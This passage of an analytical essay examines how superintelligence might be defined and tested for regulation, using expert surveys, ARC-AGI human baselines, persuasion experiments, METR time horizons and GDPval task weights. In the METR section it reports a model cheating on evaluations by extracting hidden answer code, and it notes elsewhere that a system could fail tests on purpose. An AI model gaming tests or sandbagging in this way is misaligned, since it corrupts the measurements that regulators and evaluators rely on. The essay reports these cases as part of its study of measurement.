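The gap has almost halved since 2022, but both dates have also moved closer to the present. The ratio of the two waits, shown in the last column, does not suggest that researchers are settling on one answer. In 2024 the wait was 18 years for every task and 74 for every occupation. The ratio is similar at lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the chance reached 10% by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, or after 4 years and 14 years.

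The order of the dates is stranger than the gap between them. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complex task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than such machines, yet the respondents put it decades later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers can hardly both be right.

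### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. They point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one word. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. But disruption alone would explain the gap only if respondents expected it to delay the technology by about 70 years.

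The preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), offers two further possible explanations. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may think of adoption despite the instructions. The survey contains some evidence against the first explanation. It asked people in the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). If people had seen manual work as the main obstacle, we would expect more of them to have named manual jobs.

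Slow adoption would explain a delay, but 70 years is a long time for employers to keep paying more for worse work. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He calls this the weirdest part of the exercise.

Question order seems a more promising explanation. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for the job they had named themselves. Considering specific jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

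Another result from the same survey fits this explanation. Respondents gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but even odds that it would be able to do *every* task within 24 years. They thus expected the single task to take three years longer than all tasks together. The difference is small for such a survey, and only about 250 people gave estimates for each specific task, but it also suggests that people find it easier to imagine a machine that can do everything than one that can do a particular hard task.

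If that is right, courtroom procedure could matter as much as the definition. An expert witness might quickly say yes when a judge asks whether a system outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks, but say no after counsel asks about surgery, tax law and primary school teaching in turn.

The format of the question also changes the forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the participants received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The choice between tasks and occupations had a larger effect, nearly quadrupling the wait.

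In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts suggests pooling the two questions and reporting a range. In the pooled results, experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single year does, but it combines uncertainty about the technology with uncertainty about what the question meant, and someone drafting a law can reduce only the second.

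### From "better" to "vastly better"

The definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task and includes a condition on cost, which most definitions of superintelligence lack. But it sets no minimum margin, so a machine that did everything slightly better and slightly more cheaply than human workers would qualify, whoever those workers are.

The surveys also include a question about how likely AI is to be "vastly better than humans across all professions" two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence arrives. In 2023 the median answers were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. Most respondents therefore treat "better" and "vastly better" as separate events, probably years apart and possibly decades. If these researchers are right about the pace, a ban that applies at "better" and one that applies at "significantly better" could take effect a generation apart.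 The question didn't define "vastly", so some of the spread in the answers may again come from the wording.

### Definitions with more of the blanks filled

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, uses a much more specific definition. Machines must "collectively" be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019. The relevant tasks are those listed in O*NET, a database of US occupations, except any that law or culture restricts to humans.

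This definition specifies a list of tasks, a share of them, and a human baseline with a fixed date, but leaves out cost and speed. The word "collectively" also makes it unsuitable for a ban on a particular system, since thousands of narrow programs could meet the definition together while no single program came close. Still, an inspector could begin applying it by drawing a sample of tasks from the database and finding people who do them for a living.

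The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), chose a higher human baseline. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is more demanding than some definitions of superintelligence. The median expert expects AGI in this sense in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

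Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it exists. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert appears to give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the date for even odds without the assumption must be later. This calculation is rough because medians from different questions do not strictly multiply. The 2050 date therefore differs from the AI Impacts date of 2042 in the kind of forecast as well as the definition.

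It is unclear which of the two definitions is harder to meet. The institute's leaves out manual work, which should make it easier, but it compares AI with a strong professional, while AI Impacts says only "human workers".

Metaculus, a website where people forecast answers to public questions, avoids most of these problems by replacing the general comparison with a short list of tests. Its "weakly general" AI has to do four things:

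- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test;
- learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general" AI requires a system to pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car from written instructions.

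An inspector could run these tests, and two inspectors would mostly agree on the results, except for the Turing test. But the lists measure general ability poorly. A system that outperformed every living scientist would not count as weakly general until it had been tested on an old video game. Without suitable robotics, it would also fail the stronger test because it could not build the car, even though that limitation has nothing to do with cognitive work. A system could also easily fail these tests on purpose, as it could with Arbital's efficiency test.

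The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined a "superhuman coder" in the forecast that accompanied its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The definition covers only one line of work but specifies nearly everything else. The tasks are the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing experiments, but not deciding which experiments to run. The human baseline is the best engineer at the company that has the system, and each copy must, on average, complete these tasks 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

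Under this definition, a company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 copies of the system on a twentieth of its computing power, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the copies would match the raw speed of 180,000 such engineers. This definition leaves little room to dispute whether a brilliant but extremely expensive system should count. The company's records would show how many engineers it employs and how much computing power it has, and a timed trial could measure the speed.

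The definition was not designed for regulation, and using it there would have an odd consequence. If the company hires another 200 engineers and its computing budget stays the same, it has to be able to run 12,000 copies, and a system that qualified before may no longer qualify. A system that falls short at a large company could qualify at a start-up with a dozen engineers. A drafter could fix this by replacing the ratios with absolute numbers. The harder problem is that the definition covers a single kind of work, and a definition of superintelligence would need something comparable for every other kind.

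### The same words, different people

People also disagree when the wording stays the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, participants forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

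Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of leading AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and this group was also the most likely to reply. AI Impacts surveys a much broader population, but only 10% of the people it invited in 2024 responded. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey uses to find participants.

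A difference between two surveys is weak evidence about the effect of wording unless similar people answered both. The best available evidence is the comparison within the AI Impacts surveys, though even there the instructions and question order varied. That comparison also cannot show which definition is right. The researchers who gave 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation were making forecasts, and nobody asked them which definition a court should use. Expertise in machine learning would not make them good at answering that question.

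A small survey from October 2026 suggests that experts may disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they are judging systems that already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% answered that it already existed, and 24% expected it within two years. Superintelligence had to considerably exceed the best human experts across a wide range of fields, and about 6% answered that it already existed.

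The sample is too small, and its selection too unclear, to show how common each opinion is among researchers. But these people had read the same definition and could see the same systems on the market, and they still disagreed about whether any of those systems was AGI in this sense.

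## Experiments that compare AI systems with people

In these experiments, people and an AI system attempt the same tasks, and researchers compare their scores. The researchers first have to choose the people, the tasks and the test conditions, so every experiment specifies some details that definitions of superintelligence leave open. A different choice can reverse the result, even for the same system.

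Readers can judge these choices only if the researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' abilities in chemistry and biology. Under it, a developer that uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the test people took and the one the system took. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

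### The average person and the panel

The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 members of the public tried the puzzles in 90-minute sessions. Their success rate depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average human score of 60%. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that did not make the final version. The paper also gives success rates of 66% for all attempts together and 75% when results are aggregated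 by puzzle.

Whether a model that scores 70% beats the average person therefore depends on which of the four averages one uses. A model that scores 95% beats all four, but it does worse than the testers taken together, because each puzzle in the final test was solved by at least two of them.

Both baselines have flaws. The averages probably understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted anything longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a tester who left a puzzle after six seconds had failed it. Testers earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of a fixed fee, so they had good reason to skip the hard ones.

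The panel's 100% has the opposite problem. Chollet and colleagues removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel could not have scored anything else. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, at least two of nine testers will still solve it 26% of the time, so the final version could include some puzzles that nearly everyone would fail.

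An older result shows the difference between the readings of "all humans" more clearly. Two people tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Between them, they solved every puzzle. A model that scored 99% would have beaten each person's score but not their combined score of 100%, even if they had worked separately.

The score of such a panel also depends on its size. For *H-ARC* (2024), researchers gave each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to about ten people whom they had recruited online, and at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. They expected the figure to rise if 1,000 people tried each puzzle. If a share *r* of the population can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen people solves it is

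$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one member of a panel solves it is 89% for a panel of ten and 99.9% for a panel of 30. A company could therefore choose a small panel to help its model beat "the humans", or a large one to keep the model below the human result.

### A baseline that moved

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of small interactive games, which the foundation calls environments. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the goal is and what their actions do. The headline figure is that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This follows from the selection rule, since an environment was included only if at least two of about ten people finished it.

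Individual players did much worse. Across the 25 public environments in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players did so in one environment, but only two of 14 did in another.

The foundation scores AI systems by how many actions they need compared with people. For each level that a system completes, the basic score is

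$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

At first, *h* was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on that level. The foundation later replaced the second-best player with the median player, because a lucky early choice could give one person an unusually low count. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions, the median player 30 and the system 25. The system is less efficient than the human baseline under the old rule and scores 64% for the level, but it gets the maximum of 115% under the new rule.

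Both rules are reasonable, and ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But AI systems scored below 1% at the time, so almost any rule would have put them far below people. A similar change could decide the result for a system near the threshold.

The "median player" is also a more demanding standard than it sounds, because people who didn't complete a level have no action count for it and are left out. In the environment that two of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from only those two.

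### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

A stronger test of whether AI outperforms people is to compare it with people who are good at the task and have a reason to try hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for persuasion. The researchers, several of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants.

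In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
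|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters with AI's results in the same experiment only, so the two columns don't add up to the same total in every row.)

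These people were strong competitors. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the researchers invited the top tenth. The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching led them to write longer messages with more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

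In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence per participant compared with the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

This is good evidence that AI is better than skilled people at persuading strangers in short text conversations, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that much persuasion happens between people who know each other. Nobody tested teams of people either, as the collective reading would require.

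The word "significantly" in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* is also ambiguous when applied to these results. To a statistician, a significant lead is one that chance is unlikely to explain. When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is still statistically significant. A judge who takes "significantly" to mean "by a lot" could find that AI significantly outperformed people on the day but not a few months later.

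### What a sample can prove

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average. This can't show that AI is more persuasive than everyone, because the persuaders were only a sample of people.

Suppose a share *p* of the population is better than the system. The chance that *n* randomly chosen people include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. If the system beats everyone in the sample, one can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest share that remains possible is

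$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The 132 laypeople came from a sample chosen to represent the UK population, so up to about 2.3% of that population could still be more persuasive than the AI. In a country with 50 million adults, 2.3% is more than a million people. The formula would not work with 275 in place of 132, because tournament winners and champion debaters are not a random sample of the public.

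Larger samples help, but slowly. If a system beats 100 random people, up to 3% of humanity, or 240 million people, could still be better than it. If it beats 10,000, the limit falls to 2.4 million. To show that it beats all humans, researchers would have to test almost everyone. If exactly one person in 8 billion is better, a random sample of half the world's population misses that person half the time. To reduce the chance of missing that person to 5%, the sample has to include 7.6 billion people.

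The usual way around this is to assume a distribution of ability. If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these would be scores of roughly 138, 158 and 196. The gap between the best of 10,000 and the best of 8 billion is about as large as the gap between the average person and the best of 100, so a system could beat 10,000 people and still be far behind the best person alive.

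Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each group and estimated that a new person from any group had a less than 0.1% chance of beating AI. They put AI's average effect in the first two experiments at 13.9 points. The elite debaters averaged 8.3, and because their results showed no measurable spread in ability, the researchers used the spread pooled across all groups, 0.7 points. If the normal distribution held that far out, the best of 8 billion such debaters would score about 8.3 + 6.4 × 0.7, or 12.8 points, and AI would beat every one of them.

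The same calculation gives a different answer for the tournament winners. They averaged 7.2 points, and their estimated 0.09% chance of beating AI implies a standard deviation of a little over 2 points. The best of 8 billion people like them would then score about 21 points and easily beat AI. The answer depends on the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate when each person has only a dozen or so conversations. It also depends on the assumption that scores still follow a bell curve at one person in 8 billion, which can't be tested with a few hundred people.

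A better approach is to look for the best people directly. This works for chess, where researchers can use the rating list to decide whom to invite. But most cognitive tasks, such as reading leases or calming angry customers, have no world championship, so nobody knows who is best at them.

### Judging part of a task

Even with good human baselines, a test can be misleading if it covers only part of the task. In 2018, researchers claimed that machine translation matched professional translators on a standard set of Chinese news stories translated into English. They based this claim on ratings of single sentences.

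Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked some raters to judge human and machine translations as isolated sentences and others to judge them as whole documents. Raters who saw documents preferred the human translation more strongly, because some errors are hard or impossible to spot in a single sentence. For example, a machine might translate a company's name in two different ways. Each sentence reads well, but a reader of the whole article thinks there are two companies.

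The translation systems of 2018 are long out of date, but researchers still have a reason to test fragments of a task, which are easier to grade. This remains a problem because machines may do better on fragments than on the whole task.

Something similar may be happening in AI research itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models kept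 improving on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding.

These results matter for a definition that uses the phrase "essentially all", because a system can fail to meet it by falling short on only a modest number of such tasks. But the results also depend on human judges, who may well disagree about whether a proposed experiment is useful or a philosophical argument is good, even though they would agree on whether software passed its tests.

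### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts. Three are below, with the total cost of each run.

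| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in its context window. OpenAI argued for these two features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. Astra does better with these features at no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

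Numbers like these are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so some of the apparent progress between the two models came from the change of software.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. A regulator comparing several companies' models would want the Standard harness, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago and don't have to start each turn with only their written notes. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is sensible for a leaderboard, but a statute with a 90% threshold would have to specify which harness to use.

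Other harnesses make the test conditions for AI systems even less like those for people. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a variant of one environment from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another environment, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Astra also played in a harness that let it write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and planning tools for particular games. The human testers had no such tools and no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

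Astra has passed the human baseline on ARC Prize's measure. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This does not show that it beat the best player on each level, which the best-per-task reading would require. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

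### Time, speed and money

The time allowed can also change whether AI systems or people do better. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, AI agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had 32. The agents progressed quickly at first, then gained less from extra time. A definition of superintelligence that doesn't specify a time limit therefore can't determine which group did better on these tasks. The agents used 2024 models, so the result doesn't show how today's would compare with people.

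In the persuasion experiments, AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. Without those limits, AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in around 95 seconds. With them, the difference between AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers think that AI wins by making more factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims are accurate.

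Whether AI outperforms people at persuasion depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is supposed to isolate skill, equal speed seems fair, and AI does not outperform people under that condition. If it is supposed to predict what happens when a campaign uses AI to message voters, it makes no sense to slow the system down, because the campaign won't. The second purpose is presumably the relevant one for a law about dangerous capabilities. A human team might also catch up with AI, since several people who draft replies together could send more claims than one person can.

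Cost is the condition that experimenters report least consistently, and it can favor people even when the AI system scores higher. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model passed the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, scoring 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) gives a cost of $17 per puzzle for the people who tried ARC-AGI-2, which is the harder test.

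Astra was also more expensive than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each. The foundation paid human testers roughly $12.78 for each environment they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. At the success rate for the public environments, that comes to about $35 per solved environment. The environments in Astra's test are harder, so the real figure would be higher. On these figures, Astra did the task better than people but at around ten times the price, so it would fail AI Impacts' test of "better and more cheaply".

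The result changes again if one counts different costs. ARC Prize notes that most of the testers' fee pays for their time and willingness to take part. It estimates that the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. On that basis, people are hundreds of thousands of times cheaper than Astra. An employer would care about wages, though, because that is what it would have to pay.

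### How long a task a system can do

METR's best-known measure uses people as a clock. Its researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then look at how a system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to the results. One can write it as

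$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *P* is the system's chance of success and β determines how quickly that chance falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance is 80%, is always shorter.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1. Its 80% horizon is then 3 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 7 minutes. A definition that requires a system to do a day's work "reliably" would therefore have to specify the success rate.

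eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is the estimated time a human would need to complete a task, not the time the system takes, so a system might finish a 12-hour task in minutes. The horizon also doesn't show whether the system outperforms the expert, since the expert completed the task and the system fails half the time.

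In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimates differ only in how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
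| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. At 2,000 working hours a year, the upper end of the second interval equals 5.7 years of work. The tasks are also too short for systems this capable, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

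More data would narrow the intervals, but researchers would still have to decide how to treat cheating. An employer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure. A safety inspector might worry more about a model that can break into the grading system than about one that can't, and excluding the attempts in which a model cheated would hide that ability. Prompts and the wording of instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so the developer and the tester can both influence the result.

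A court that wanted an independent expert would not be satisfied with this test either, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software in January, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026).

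Time horizons are also awkward for defining a margin. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a law set the margin at "ten times the human baseline", how much a system had to improve would depend on where it started.

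Horizons also depend on how much the model can write down before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that Astra's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without first working through the problem in writing. The estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so one can't subtract it from METR's figures. The technology writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that tests favour tidy tasks with answers that a machine can grade, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work.

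### Choices that have to come first

Once the humans, tasks and conditions are specified, an experiment can estimate both scores and their uncertainty. It can also show which of these choices affect the result. In persuasion by text, the winner was the same whether the humans were laypeople, canvassers or world champions, but the speed limit changed the winner. Someone drafting a definition of superintelligence who knew this could spend less time defining "expert" and more time specifying the conditions.

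Experiments can help drafters see what a proposed number would mean, though they can't determine what share of tasks should count as "essentially all" or how large a lead should count as significant. For example, AI would have met a required margin of 5 points against the canvassers, whom it beat by 5.9, but not against the elite debaters, whom it beat by 4.6.

These choices have to come before the test, because anyone who has seen the scores can pick the baseline that gives the answer they want. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans in advance partly for this reason, and a regulator could do the same by publishing a protocol. The protocol would need rules on details that sound minor, such as whether looking at a puzzle for six seconds counts as an attempt and whether cheating counts as a failure. It would also need a rule for choosing the harness. For a ban, using the highest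 score from any permitted harness seems safest, since a poor harness can make a capable system look weak.

"All humans" is the only standard that cannot be tested by sampling. A percentile is much easier to test. If a system beats 300 randomly chosen members of a profession at a task, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the profession is better at it. This experiment is feasible for a single task, but 1,000 tasks would take 300,000 test sessions. These would cost about $39 million at the rate ARC Prize paid members of the public, roughly $130 for 90 minutes. Surgeons and tax lawyers would charge more, and many of their tasks take longer. A regulator would probably have to test a small selection of tasks instead, and could choose them by what people are paid to do, as the benchmarks GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do.

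## Measurements of economically valuable work

Paid work has an advantage over "cognitive tasks" as the basis for a definition, because market data already show which work people buy and what they pay for it. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter relies on this advantage. But anyone measuring that work would have to make several decisions before collecting data, and each could change the result.

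### What counts as valuable work

A system without a robot body can't roof houses, cook or bathe patients, which counts against it if physical work is included. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, but the two best-known tests of paid work do, so neither can show by itself that a system meets the Charter's definition.

Unpaid work raises a similar problem. A nanny and a father may do the same things with the same child, but only the nanny's work appears in wage statistics. Someone drafting a definition could value the father's time at the nanny's rate. Doing this for all unpaid work would add a huge amount of childcare, cooking and cleaning to the total, most of it physical.

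The value of paid work could be measured by hours, wages, output or profit. Weighting by hours counts a surgeon and a hospital porter equally, while weighting by wages counts the surgeon several times as much. Output includes what machines, land and buildings contribute, so an industry that owns a lot of property counts for more by output than by wages. Profit depends on competition as well as ability. If AI companies undercut each other until prices barely cover costs, their systems could do most of the world's work while the companies make very little profit. A company could also pass a profit test, such as the reported $100 billion one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, by selling a popular product that doesn't outperform any human.

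None of these measures includes consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was giving people in the United States a surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026. A definition that counts only wages or profits would therefore leave out much of the value of a free chatbot.

Whoever drafts the definition must also choose a country and a year. In a country where most people farm, a system that does all the office work doesn't do most of the work.

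### How to build and weight a list

A common starting point is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It breaks each occupation down into tasks and uses surveys to rate how frequent, important and relevant each task is. Wage data come separately from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced the test of the same name, shows how to turn the ratings into weights. The researchers divide each of a task's three ratings by the highest rating on that scale and average the results, which gives the task a score *a*. Dividing *a* by the total for the occupation gives the task's share of that occupation. They also calculate each occupation's total wages, *W*, by multiplying the number of workers by their average pay. A regulator could combine the two and give task *t* in occupation *o* the weight

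$$w_{o,t}=W_o\,\frac{a_{o,t}}{\sum_u a_{o,u}}$$

where the sum runs over all the tasks in the occupation. The weights of all tasks then add up to the economy's total wages, and "most" could mean more than half of that total.

The ratings are a poor substitute for hours or value, though. Suppose a pilot's job includes filling in a log, rated 7 out of 7 for frequency and 2 out of 5 for importance, and handling an engine failure, rated 1 for frequency and 5 for importance. If both tasks are fully relevant, the log scores 0.80 and the engine failure 0.71, so the method assigns more of the pilot's wages to the log.

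The choice of weights can turn a majority into a minority, as the figures for GDPval's own tasks show. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage in that occupation. The full test has 1,320 tasks with an average value of $391, or about $517,000 in total. A quarter of the tasks are worth $71 or less, half are worth $147 or less, and three quarters are worth $354 or less. Now take a system that beats professionals at exactly the cheapest three quarters. Even if every task were worth the maximum for its quarter, these 990 tasks would add up to only

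$$330\times(\$70.70+\$147.31+\$354.12)\approx\$189{,}000$$

The system therefore outperforms people at 75% of the tasks but at no more than 37% of the work by value. A few expensive tasks account for much of the remaining value. The most expensive is worth $32,029, which is 6% of the total and as much as 217 tasks of median value. The example is plausible because the models in the first GDPval results did best on tasks that take less than two hours.

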